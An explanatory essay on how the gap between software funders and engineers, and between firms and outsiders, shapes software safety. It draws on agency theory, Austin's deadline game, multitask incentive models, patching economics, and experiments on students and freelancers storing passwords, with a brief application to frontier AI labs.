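# How the split between funders and engineers affects software safety, in ordinary firms and frontier AI labs

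## Who pays for software, who builds it, and where their interests part

The people who pay for software rarely write it. *Funders* (investors, a parent company or a client) put up the money and expect a return or a working product. *Engineers* (programmers, testers, designers and, in AI companies, researchers) do the work. The two groups want partly different things and have different information. An engineer knows which tests nobody ran, while a funder sees a demonstration, a release date and a bill. Both differences affect how much care goes into the product.

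Software can also harm *outsiders*, people who neither fund nor build it, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. So interests can differ between funders and engineers within a firm, and also between the firm as a whole and outsiders. Even if the engineers do exactly what the funders want, the firm can still endanger outsiders.

Both gaps matter most for *safety-relevant software*, meaning software whose failure can injure people or cause large losses to outsiders. The code that controls a car's brakes is one example.

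### The chain of delegation

Economists study the gap inside the firm as a problem of principal and agent. The *principal* delegates work; the *agent* does it and knows more about how it went. When a hospital hires a software house to write its booking system, the hospital is the principal and the software house is the agent. ("Agent" here always means a person or a firm, never an AI system, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same theory to artificial agents, which it takes to have no interests of their own.)

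*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. Software engineers have a lot of this authority because they make hundreds of small choices that no contract mentions. The paper divides the cost of the arrangement into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, such as code reviews. The agent spends money on bonding, or guarantees, such as a contractor's promise to fix faults for free. The residual loss is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would have served the principal best.

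Their analysis covers only owners and top managers, but they pointed out that the problem exists "at every level of management in firms", since a manager who depends on other people's cooperation cannot control them perfectly or at no cost. A typical software company with outside investors has at least four of these relationships, and each party in the middle of the chain is an agent to those above and a principal to those below.

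| Party | What they decide | Their part in the money | What they can see of the software's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Whether to invest, and usually who sits on the board | Supply it and claim the returns | Revenue, growth, news of failures |
| Board | Who runs the company, and its largest commitments | Approves the budget | Executives' reports, and any audit the board orders |
| Executives | Products, release dates, staff numbers | Divide the budget among teams | Progress reports, demonstrations, complaints, outages |
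| Managers | Who does which task, and by when | Allot staff and hours | Finished features, missed deadlines, test results, sometimes the code |
| Engineers | How to build it, what to test, what to leave for later | Spend their own working time | The code itself, with the flaws they know about |

Money flows down this chain, and knowledge about quality is lost on the way up. Engineers also lack information that managers have. Wiese (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, observes that developers often cannot say where a deadline came from or what a delay would cost the business, while business managers see the pressure they create and the failures that follow but not the flawed code in between.

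### Hidden actions, shortcuts and technical debt

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave two reasons why a funder can't simply check an engineer's work. The first is *hidden action*, a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe, such as an engineer's decision to skip a test. Hidden action does harm because results depend on luck as well as effort, so the principal can't reliably work backwards from a bad result to bad work. A program may run for years without trouble even though nobody tested it, or crash in its first week despite careful testing. In the textbook case of car insurance, the insurer cannot tell whether the owner forgot to lock the car or an expert thief picked the lock (CORE Econ, *Market successes and failures*).

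Arrow's other reason is hidden information. The principal may see the agent's action but cannot judge it, because the agent has noticed something the principal has not. For example, a manager may see an engineer mark a component as ready, while only the engineer knows that it crashed twice last month for unknown reasons.

A *shortcut* is a flaw that an engineer knowingly leaves in software to save time. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) retells an example from Robert Austin of Harvard Business School. A team at a manufacturing company was installing software in a new plant. The developers knew that the plant could not run without it and that a failure would be expensive. When they fell behind, they took a shortcut to make the deadline, knowing that it would eventually crash the system, at a time when their part in it would be less obvious.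 The software failed a few months later, as they had expected, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have. The company is unnamed and nobody else seems to have checked the story, so it illustrates the behaviour but is not evidence of how common it is.

*Technical debt* is the burden that shortcuts and postponed maintenance leave for later. For example, a team that copies the same block of code into ten places will have to make every future change to it ten times. The metaphor goes back to *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on a program for managing securities. The extra work that a flaw causes is the interest, and removing the flaw is the repayment. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, traces much of this debt to the tension between good engineering practice and other pressures, and adds that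 not all the reasons for it are bad. Wiese notes that a team can also build up debt by doing nothing, for example by never updating the outside code libraries its product relies on.

However, technical debt does not always make software unsafe. The research definition that Wiese quotes limits technical debt to internal qualities, mainly how easily engineers can maintain and extend the system, so a program can be hard to maintain but still safe to use. Yet Wiese's list of debt types also includes missing tests and passwords stored in plain text, which can hurt people. The amount of technical debt a company has is therefore a weak guide to how safe its software is, unless one knows what the debt consists of.

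### Three ways to end up with too little safety

Suppose a firm releases a program without testing it properly, and it fails. At least three explanations are possible, and discussions of software quality often conflate them. Asking what would have changed if the funder had been able to watch everything the engineers did can help separate them.

In the plant, it would have changed the outcome. The company would surely have preferred a late installation to a shutdown, and the developers gave it less safety than it wanted and was paying for. This is the classic agency problem, and the usual remedies are to inspect the work and to reward people for how the software performs later as well as for delivering it on time. CORE Econ calls such incentives a partial solution because they cost something and seldom remove the problem. The developers in Austin's story acted out of fear that a missed deadline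 would hurt their careers, not out of laziness, and the company had set both the deadline and the penalty. Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, therefore uses a formal model to argue for a remedy in how managers set deadlines.

In other cases, engineers want to do more than the funder will pay for. StickyMinds' *Will Tighter Deadlines Improve Software Quality* quotes a developer who complained that programmers could test only in their spare time, and that managers marked them down as unproductive if they tested too much. "No one ever, ever got a bad review for shoving out sloppy, unmaintainable software," the developer wrote. This is one person's grievance in a trade publication, but if it is accurate, closer monitoring would make matters worse, because managers would notice more of the testing they penalize. A bonus for diligence wouldn't help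 either if the budget includes no time for careful work.

The remedy depends on why the funder says no. Sometimes the funder understands the risk, would bear the loss, and has better uses for the money, in which case there may be nothing to fix. Engineers can want more polish than a product is worth. Wiese gives the clearest case, which is that technical debt in an old system nobody will modify again does no harm, so removing it is a waste. At other times the funder refuses because nobody has explained what the money would buy. Better communication would help then, and perhaps so would giving engineers the authority to delay a release.

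Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, thinks this failure of communication so important that principal–agent theory is the wrong tool for ethical problems in software. The theory looks for conflicting motives. Gogoll describes organisations in which the developer is willing to speak, the manager is willing to listen, and the warning still gets lost. It happens in three ways:

- Knowledge sits in different heads. The developer knows how the system behaves and the manager knows who will use it, and judging a risk takes both.
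- The developer may not see that a fact matters. Someone who knows that a storage layer keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it will tend to regard this as a technical trade-off and not as a question of privacy.
- When the developer does see it and speaks up, colleagues may trust the technical half of the warning and discount the rest as outside the developer's field.

If Gogoll is right, training courses, review boards and reporting channels will each fall short when a firm tries only one of them, because each addresses at most one of the three. The argument is conceptual, though it draws on earlier field studies of AI teams, and it slightly overstates the case against agency theory. Arrow had already conceded that complex contracts are costly to write, that superiors judge people on criteria nobody could have stated in advance, and that professional ethics and reputation influence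 people in ways that money does not. The developer in StickyMinds also faced an incentive problem, which mutual understanding cannot remove while performance reviews stay as they are. But Gogoll does identify a limit on what pay and monitoring can achieve, since they cannot elicit a warning that the engineer does not know to give.

In the remaining case, funders and engineers agree on how much testing to do, but they choose less than outsiders would, because outsiders bear part of the damage. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who caused it an *externality*. A company that sells cheap internet-connected cameras with weak passwords creates one when criminals take over the cameras and use them to attack somebody else's website. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares insecure machines to air pollution and traffic jams. It also describes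 medical records systems, which hospital directors and insurers buy to control costs and manage accounts, although the privacy at stake is the patients'.

Letting the funder watch everything would not help here, and might even help the firm deliver too little safety more efficiently. Arrow's theory can be stretched to cover this case by treating the person who causes an accident as the agent and the victim as the principal, though he admits this is an odd use of language. An ordinary principal sets the terms of payment before the agent acts, but a future accident victim can't, so someone else, usually a court or a regulator, has to set them.

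Anderson and Moore report the legal theorists' rule that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, and illustrate it with cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes. If the explanation holds, protecting the bank from its customers' claims also removed a signal by which its owners might have learned that staff were doing poor work.

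Liability has its own difficulties. Anderson and Moore doubt that a company like Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made vendors bear all software risk, because one flaw can affect many customers at once. A fine may also fail to change how engineers work. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions, since its behaviour is the outcome of many individual bargains. A fine on the company first costs its owners money, and it changes what engineers do only if the board, the executives and the managers each pass the pressure on.

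### Why software makes the problem sharp

All of this also occurs outside software. Arrow's favourite example is the doctor, whose diligence the patient cannot check. But three features make software a hard case.

At delivery, a program that works in the demonstration looks the same whether or not anyone tested the rare situations in which it breaks. Anderson and Moore argue that buyers who cannot recognise secure software will not pay extra for it, and that vendors then have little reason to produce it, much as good used cars disappear from a market where buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. Often even the vendor does not know how secure its product is. Every customer can see and reward an early release, however. Anderson and Moore consider "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

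Failures also come late. In the plant, the failure took a few months to appear, and by then the team had been credited with meeting its deadline. Rewards for good work follow sprints (planning periods of a few weeks), quarterly targets and annual reviews. If a flaw takes longer than that to appear, the engineer may have changed teams, the manager may have been promoted and an early investor may have sold their shares.

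When software fails, the failure is hard to trace to one person. Gogoll credits this "problem of many hands" to a 1980 work by Dennis Thompson on how responsibility spreads when many people share a decision. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updated her account. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups write separate modules, often on top of code from other firms, and the program depends on other programs and on hardware that may be at fault. Machine learning involves even more people, since one team chooses the data, another trains the model, a third monitors it, and all of them may start from a model that a different company trained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also notes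 that it can be difficult to link a person directly to a harm when people and machines share the tasks.

Calling an error a "bug" gives developers a further excuse. People expect large programs to contain errors, so the results of careless work can pass for bad luck. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some error is part of any statistical method. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. Its developers can call each missed tumour expected, and if the accuracy later drops they can call that a bug too, when the real cause may be negligence or a change in the patients. Cooper and colleagues describe tracing the harms that come from reused models as a technical challenge that engineers can address. But the people who would have to pay for the record-keeping are often those whom the records might embarrass.

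### The question about frontier AI labs

*Frontier AI labs* are the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They face all of these difficulties, but they may differ from ordinary software firms in who owns and controls them, what the law makes them pay for, and how much a damaged reputation would hurt them. Do any of these differences narrow either gap?

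Narrowing the gap between funders' and engineers' interests may not narrow the gap between the company's interests and the public's. An engineer who holds shares in a lab is also, in a small way, a funder, which should bring the engineer's interests closer to those of the other funders. But the shares also give the engineer a reason to welcome an early release whose risks fall on strangers. Liability can narrow the gap between the company and the public, provided that the people harmed can show which company's model caused the damage. Reputation could narrow both gaps, but only after someone outside the lab has noticed the failure and customers, staff or investors have cared enough to leave.

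## Economic models of shortcuts and safety effort

The developers in Austin's plant story took their shortcut because they feared that missing a deadline would hurt their careers. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, Austin modeled that fear and concluded, surprisingly, that a manager can eliminate shortcuts by tightening deadlines.

### Austin's deadline game

Two developers, Ana and Ben, work for the same manager and compete for promotions and pay rises. Each gets a task with a deadline. Each deadline has an independent probability p of being unrealistic, meaning that nobody could do the job properly in time. Ana knows whether her own deadline is unrealistic but not whether Ben's is.

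A developer with a realistic deadline does good work and has nothing to decide. A developer with an unrealistic one can report a delay and do the job properly, or take a shortcut and deliver on time. The manager cannot tell a shortcut from good work. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set out the three penalties that decide the game:

- C is the career penalty. It falls on a developer who reports a delay while the other one appears to be on time. If both report delays, neither looks worse than the other and nobody pays it.
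- Q₁ is what each developer suffers when one of them takes a shortcut, because bad software hurts the company's image and therefore everyone who works there.
- Q₂ is what each suffers when both take shortcuts.

The model assumes that C > Q₂ > Q₁ > 0, so developers care about quality but more about their careers. The table gives Ana's expected penalty before she learns what kind of deadline she has. It uses Basten and colleagues' values, C = 4, Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 3.

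| What they do when a deadline is unrealistic | Ana's expected penalty | p = 0.4 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report delays | p(1 − p)C | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Ana takes shortcuts, Ben reports delays | pQ₁ | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Ana reports delays, Ben takes shortcuts | p(C + Q₁) | 2.40 | 5.40 |
| Both take shortcuts | p²Q₂ + 2p(1 − p)Q₁ | 1.44 | 2.79 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. At p = 0.4, Ana and Ben would each have a lower penalty if both reported delays (0.96) than if both took shortcuts (1.44). But if Ben reports delays, Ana can lower her penalty to 0.80 by taking shortcuts. Ben has the same incentive, so they both take shortcuts. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.9, Ana has no reason to take shortcuts if Ben reports delays, because doing so would raise her penalty from 0.36 to 1.80.

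The switch happens at a critical probability, which is easy to derive. Suppose Ana has an unrealistic deadline and expects Ben to report a delay if he has one too. If she reports a delay, she pays C only when Ben's deadline turns out to be realistic, so her expected penalty is (1 − p)C. A shortcut costs her Q₁ for certain. She therefore reports the delay when (1 − p)C ≤ Q₁, or

p ≥ 1 − Q₁/C.

With the numbers in the table, the critical probability is 0.5. When p is below this value, Ana and Ben take a shortcut every time they face an unrealistic deadline, so the share of tasks with shortcuts equals p. Austin predicts that this share drops to zero when p reaches 0.5.

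### Why slack can fail

Managers who worry about shortcuts usually add slack to the schedule, which lowers p. If p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of tasks with shortcuts falls from 30 to 10 per cent. But if p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the share can rise from zero to 40 per cent. INFORMS, which published the study, attributed this to stigma. One more missed deadline attracts little notice when they are common, but slack makes them rare, so a developer who still misses one stands out.

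Slack also takes time, and developers can waste it. Basten and colleagues mention that developers who know the real estimate may slow down or add features that nobody asked for.

Austin advised firms to add time to their best estimates when planning and subtract time from them when setting deadlines for developers. The deadlines then become stretch goals that few people regularly meet. Ladha, in a university model answer on the article, points out that the manager in the model wants to minimise total cost and cares about quality only because shortcuts are expensive later.

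### What the result depends on

The prediction of zero shortcuts depends on Ana and Ben trusting each other. If Ana expects Ben to take shortcuts, she does better to take them too. Even at p = 0.9, her loss would be 5.40 if she alone reported delays and 2.79 if she also took shortcuts. Both taking shortcuts is an equilibrium at every value of p. Above the critical probability there is a second equilibrium, in which neither takes them, and Austin assumes that developers will reach this one because it is better for both. With the numbers in the table, at p = 0.6 Ana should report a delay only if she is at least 87 per cent sure that Ben would do the same, and at p = 0.9 she still needs to be 64 per cent sure. This may be why shortcuts persisted above the critical probability when Basten and colleagues tested the game on students.

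The result also depends on the manager judging developers against each other. If the manager punished every delay, whatever the colleague did, Ana would compare C with Q₁ directly and, since C is larger, take the shortcut at any level of time pressure. Tight deadlines remove shortcuts only if the manager doesn't punish developers for a delay when both are late.

Reporting a delay also has to give the developer more time. In the game, a developer who admits to being late then finishes the job properly, but in a firm with a fixed launch date, the manager may hear the warning and ship the product anyway.

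The model's other simplifications matter less for its logic but limit where it applies. Basten and colleagues note that p is the same for both developers, although a skilled developer can meet deadlines that a weaker one can't. Real developers can also work nights to avoid the choice, or take shortcuts even when the deadline is realistic. Teams that discuss progress daily fit the model badly because their members know a good deal about each other's deadlines. Ladha objects that real projects have lead developers who understand the code, and that constant unrealistic deadlines could exhaust people. The Shape of Code's *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) calls the analysis interesting but of no practical use, because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties.

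That last objection is a strong one against setting p on purpose, because a manager who doesn't know Q₁ and C cannot tell whether tighter deadlines will push the team over the threshold or just produce more shortcuts on the way to it. The formula also suggests that reducing the career penalty, C, is a safer remedy, since this lowers the threshold and doesn't require exact numbers. With Q₁ = 2, halving C from 8 to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. Basten and colleagues also suggest rewarding employees more for quality than for punctuality. However, The Shape of Code observes that developers may always ask for more time if delays carry no penalty.

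### Rewarding what managers can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that ordinary bonuses can do similar damage even without unrealistic deadlines or the career fears of Austin's developers. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to stop teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

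The model carries over to software directly. An engineer divides effort between features, t₁, and testing, t₂. The work is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the firm and costs the engineer K(t₁, t₂) in effort. (Holmstrom and Milgrom write C for this cost; K avoids confusion with Austin's career penalty.) The firm can measure feature work, with some error, but cannot measure testing at all. What it observes is

x = t₁ + ε,

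where ε is random error with variance σ². It pays a fixed salary β plus a bonus of α for each unit of x. If r stands for the engineer's dislike of risk, the job is worth this much to the engineer:

αt₁ + β − K(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

K₁ and K₂ are the costs of a little more work on features and on testing. The engineer works on features until K₁ = α and on testing until K₂ = 0, so they test only as much as they would without any reward. That amount can be above zero because the model assumes that people do some work willingly.

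Now the firm raises the bonus, and the engineer spends an extra hour on features. If the two tasks compete for the same time and energy, the extra hour makes testing more of a burden. To get back to K₂ = 0, the engineer cuts testing by K₁₂/K₂₂ hours, where K₁₂ is the amount by which feature work raises the marginal cost of testing and K₂₂ is the amount by which testing raises its own. The firm chooses the bonus that maximises the joint gain, B − K − ½rα²σ², knowing how the engineer will respond. The best bonus is

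α = (B₁ − B₂·K₁₂/K₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(K₁₁ − K₁₂²/K₂₂)],

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more feature work and a little more testing. The top line is the value of an extra hour on features minus the value of the testing it displaces. The bottom line shrinks the bonus when the measure is unreliable and the engineer dislikes risk.

Suppose an extra hour on features is worth $100 to the firm and displaces half an hour of testing. If testing is worth $150 an hour, the numerator is $100 − $75 = $25, so the firm should pay a bonus of at most a quarter of what the feature work seems to be worth. If testing is worth $250 an hour, the numerator is −$25, and the firm should pay no bonus for features. Counting finished features perfectly (σ² = 0) would not change this, because the problem is that the firm can't measure testing.

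Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case in which the engineer cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are split between tasks. With a fixed salary, the engineer works a reasonable day and divides it as the firm asks. With any bonus on features, however small, the engineer puts all the effort into features. If the product is worthless without some testing, the best contract is therefore a fixed salary, even for an engineer who doesn't mind risk.

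Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why homeowners seldom put a bonus for punctuality into a building contract, although delays are common and unpleasant. Commercial builders often work under such clauses, and there the buyer can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom admitted that homeowners might also avoid the clause because they keep changing the design, which would void it. They found further support in fast-food chains. Franchisees, who owned their restaurants, kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chain typically had no explicit incentive pay. On their account, a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that somebody else owns.

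A codebase is an asset of this kind. The firm owns it, its condition is hard to value, and an engineer can let it deteriorate while producing many features. One would expect technical debt where firms reward output and rely on engineers' goodwill for maintenance.

Most engineers get a salary rather than a piece rate, so the formula does not describe their contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it suited piece rates and commissions best. But a promotion works much like a bonus if reviewers count features when deciding it. The managers in the complaint StickyMinds quoted penalised developers for testing too much, which goes further than anything in the model.

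A firm that measures the neglected task badly only moves the problem. If it pays for the number of tests, for example, it may get many trivial ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. They discuss two remedies that need no new measure. The firm can split the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, which in software would mean a separate testing team on salaries without bonuses. It can also use rules instead of rewards. A rule that nobody may release code without a review stops engineers from skipping review to earn a bonus, provided that the reviewers don't have a quota of their own.

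### Selling first and fixing later

A firm can also release faulty software even when its funders and engineers agree completely. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; revised 2006) models a vendor's choice between fixing bugs before release and patching them afterwards.

Their argument starts from the cost of repairs. A car maker that discovers a faulty part has to replace it in every car, whereas a software vendor writes a patch once and can send it to every customer for almost nothing. If a patch costs $1 million to write, that is $100 per customer for a vendor with 10,000 customers and ten cents for one with 10 million. The income from an early release grows with the number of customers while the cost of the patch stays the same, so a vendor in a larger market has more reason to release early, with more bugs, and fix them later. In the model, market size does not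 affect the quality of physical goods in this way. A vendor that invests more in its ability to patch can also enter the market sooner.

In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The likely reason is that a monopolist sells to fewer customers than would be socially optimal, so it gains less from releasing early and patching. The 2003 version also considers two competing firms. The firm whose product customers value more enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and receive better support afterwards.

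August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, add that customers help to find bugs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day. The company's testers cannot reproduce some of these faults, which depend on the customer's own machine. But when a vendor releases early, users suffer crashes and attacks, some stop trusting the vendor, and new customers arrive more slowly. Their model makes the loss of goodwill proportional to the number of remaining bugs and the number of users, so a bug found while there are few users does little damage. In the model, more error reports do not always justify an earlier release, and sometimes the vendor should wait.

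Later models change who finds the bugs and who pays for them. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) find that vendors can raise their expected profits by offering bug bounties, which are rewards for outside hackers who report weaknesses to the vendor. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) covers software that vendors run on their own machines. These vendors bear a larger share of the cost of defects than vendors whose customers run the software themselves.

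In these models, the vendor cares about bugs because customers can complain, leave or stay away. That incentive works tolerably for a word processor, whose users accept some crashes in return for having it a year sooner. It works badly for the software in a car's brakes, because a failure can injure pedestrians, who aren't customers and gain nothing from the early release. Patching the software later doesn't undo their injuries.

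### A worked example

In an invented example that shows both gaps, an engineer has to decide whether to delay a release for a safety review. The review would remove a 2 per cent chance that the software will fail. A failure would cost the firm $5 million and outsiders $20 million, while the delay would cost the firm $30,000.

In this example, the engineer cares only about money, and nobody else can see whether the review took place. If the release is late, the engineer loses $5,000, perhaps through a smaller bonus. If the software fails, there is a 10 per cent chance that the firm traces the failure to the engineer, who then loses $20,000.

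| Whose money | Cost of doing the review | Expected cost of skipping it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $5,000 | 2% × 10% × $20,000 = $40 | Skip |
| Firm | $30,000 | 2% × $5 million = $100,000 | Review |
| Firm and outsiders together | $30,000 | 2% × $25 million = $500,000 | Review |

The engineer skips a review worth $100,000 to the firm to avoid a personal loss of $5,000. Harsher blame would be a poor remedy. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to outweigh the $5,000, or $250,000 if the firm could trace every failure, and few employees could pay either amount. Making the review a condition of release, or no longer charging the engineer for the delay, would be much cheaper for the firm. Making the firm liable for the outsiders' losses would not help by itself. The firm would want the review even more, but the engineer would still be weighing an expected penalty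 of $40 against a loss of $5,000.

The delay might instead cost $300,000 if a competitor is about to launch. The review is still worth $100,000 to the firm, so the firm now wants to skip it too, just as the engineer does. But the review is worth $500,000 to everyone together, which is more than the delay costs. Because the engineer and the funder agree, better monitoring would not get the review done. An engineer who insisted on the review out of conscience would be disobeying the firm, but would also be the outsiders' best protection.

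Liability does help in this case. The firm would choose the review if it had to pay at least half of the outsiders' losses, since 2 per cent of $15 million is $300,000. This assumes the firm could afford to pay and the victims could prove their case.

### When a shortcut is efficient

If the cost of the delay rises again, to $600,000, the review costs more than the $500,000 it is worth to everyone combined, and skipping it is efficient in the economist's sense. Defenders of shortcuts say that much real software is like this. They argue that testing takes time engineers could spend on something better, customers want the product now, and a patch is cheap. *Sell First, Fix Later* supports them insofar as it shows that a vendor can be too slow and too careful.

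The objection is right that a known flaw does not prove that anyone made a bad decision, but neither does a failure. In the example, skipping the review causes no failure 98 times in 100, and the other two cases would not show that skipping it was a bad decision. By the same reasoning, a long run of releases without accidents is weak evidence of good judgement.

A shortcut is an agency failure if a fully informed funder would have paid to avoid it, as the firm would in the first version of the example. If the funder would have accepted the risk, but not if it also had to pay for outsiders' losses, the firm was saving money at other people's expense. The shortcut is efficient only if a fully informed funder would have accepted the risk even when it had to pay for those losses.

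Both tests require an estimate of the risk, and often only the engineer has one. If the delay costs $30,000, the review is worth doing for the firm when it cuts the chance of failure by more than 0.6 percentage points, and for everyone together when it cuts it by more than 0.12 points. A manager who doesn't know whether the review would cut the risk by 2 points or 0.1 points cannot tell whether skipping it is efficient or reckless.

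An engineer who takes an efficient shortcut has little reason to hide it, so a later investigator should find a written note of the flaw, a decision by someone who controls the budget, and money set aside for the repair. The developers in Austin's plant chose a flaw that would surface late, which suggests their shortcut was not efficient. Managers are agents too, so a manager's signature is weaker evidence if that manager was also under pressure to meet the date.

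A pattern across many decisions is better evidence of why engineers take shortcuts than any single decision. Efficient shortcuts should be rarer where failure is more dangerous, so a car maker should take fewer of them in the brakes than in the radio. If shortcuts cluster just before deadlines and performance reviews, regardless of how dangerous a failure would be, engineers are probably responding to their own rewards.

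An efficient shortcut can still be unfair. When the firm skips the review to save $600,000, it takes on an expected loss of $100,000 and imposes an expected loss of $400,000 on outsiders. The expected net gain is $100,000, but outsiders get none of it unless somebody makes the firm compensate them.

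## Experiments with developers under deadlines and paying clients

For twenty years nobody tested Austin's prediction that tighter deadlines could eliminate shortcuts. Basten and colleagues then had students play Austin's game in two laboratory experiments.

### Austin's game in the laboratory

The students were finishing a software development course at a German university, in which they had built a product with customers from industry. In the first experiment, 48 of them made choices without writing any code. Each played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another. Every round paid eight points minus any penalties, and the students earned €18.26 on average. Basten and colleagues varied the time pressure by giving each student one of four probabilities that a deadline would be unrealistic. In the second experiment, 124 other students built small web pages over 11 rounds and earned €15.76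 on average. After each round, students learned whether their partner had delivered good work but not whether the partner's deadline had been realistic.

Austin's model predicts a complete switch from shortcuts to good work at 0.5, but the students showed no such break.

| Experiment | Probability of an unrealistic deadline | How often students reported the delay | How often the partner must report for reporting to pay | Shortcuts per 100 tasks |
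|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.4 | 25% | never pays | 30 |
| Choices only | 0.6 | 58% | 87% | 25 |
| Choices only | 0.75 | 56% | 73% | 33 |
| Choices only | 0.9 | 79% | 64% | 19 |
| Programming | 0.4 | 43% | never pays | 26 |
| Programming | 0.5 | 55% | 100% | 24 |
| Programming | 0.7 | 63% | 77% | 27 |
| Programming | 0.9 | 60% | 64% | 36 |

When students only made choices, shortcuts became rare only at 0.9, and only after practice. Both partners chose good work about 60 per cent of the time in the first 24 rounds, and almost always after they had changed partners. Basten and colleagues could not locate the actual threshold, but in this experiment it seems to lie between 0.75 and 0.9, well above the predicted 0.5. In the programming experiment, shortcuts stayed common at every level of pressure.

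The fourth column, which follows from the penalties, may explain why. At a probability of 0.6, real partners reported delays 58 per cent of the time, well short of the required 87 per cent, so the shortcut was the better choice in any single round. Partners reported delays often enough to make reporting worthwhile only at 0.9 in the choice experiment. On this reading, Austin was right about the incentives but wrong to assume that developers would trust each other. Repeated play complicates the calculation, since a student may report a delay now to win the partner's trust for later rounds. Several students took a shortcut in the last round of the choice experiment because their partner could no longer retaliate.

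Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can be the "best friend" of software engineering, but that depends on how one counts shortcuts. In the programming experiment, students with an unrealistic deadline took the shortcut less often at 0.9 than at 0.4 (40 against 58 per cent of the time). However, students faced such deadlines about twice as often at 0.9, so the number of shortcuts rose from 26 to 36 per 100 tasks. A manager responsible for the software afterwards should care more about the number of shortcuts per 100 tasks.

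The main test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the 1,524 decisions in the choice experiment as independent, although 48 people made them and partners reacted to each other. When Basten and colleagues compared pairs instead of decisions, they found a significant trend towards good work in the second half of the choice experiment, but none in the programming experiment. They had also chosen penalties that favoured cooperation. In an earlier trial with a predicted threshold of two-thirds, students did not settle on reporting delays even at 0.9.

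Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments can show whether the frequency of unrealistic deadlines changes people's choices. However, participants worked in teams of two and had points at stake instead of careers. The penalty for bad software came at the end of the same round, whereas the developers in Austin's plant had months before the system failed. Shortcuts are probably more tempting when the penalty comes later and may fall on somebody else, so the experiments may understate the problem. They also didn't test what happens when the firm's interests conflict with the public's, because nobody outside the game could be harmed.

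### A client who does not ask for security

*If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment closer to a real commission than the group's earlier laboratory studies. In those studies, 40 computer science students programmed a website's registration page. None of the 20 students whose instructions left out security stored users' passwords securely, compared with 12 of the 20 who were asked to. Many of those who failed said they would have done better for a real employer.

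The researchers posed as a start-up that ran a website for sharing sports photos and had just lost its developer. They hired freelancers on Freelancer.com to finish the registration page, offered to pay either €100 or €200, and asked only some of them to store the passwords securely. Of the 43 freelancers who delivered a valid solution, one suspected a study, and the researchers left him out of the main analysis.

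A secure site passes each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse, and stores only the result. Someone who steals the database then cannot simply read the passwords. The table shows the number of freelancers whose first submission used some form of hashing.

| | €100 | €200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client asked for security | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 | 13 of 21 |
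| Client did not mention it | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 21 |

These figures come from the original paper, for which the publisher later issued a corrigendum. Asking had a statistically significant effect, but pay did not. With about ten people in each group, the study could detect only large effects, and Naiakshina and colleagues warn against concluding that pay makes no difference.

This experiment directly tests what a client gets without asking for safety. The freelancers believed that the client was real and that outsiders would use the site. When the client didn't ask for safety, 17 of 21 left the passwords exposed. A client trying out the finished page can't see whether the database holds hashed or readable passwords, so the developer's choice is a hidden action.

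One explanation is that the freelancers could have stored passwords securely but saw no reason to. Ten said that the client's requirements should include security. The researchers asked 18 who had stored passwords in plain text to fix this, and 12 then used hashing. The extra work took a median of about three hours. One of the 18 called it "a piece of cake" and needed ten minutes, while another asked for €20 more.

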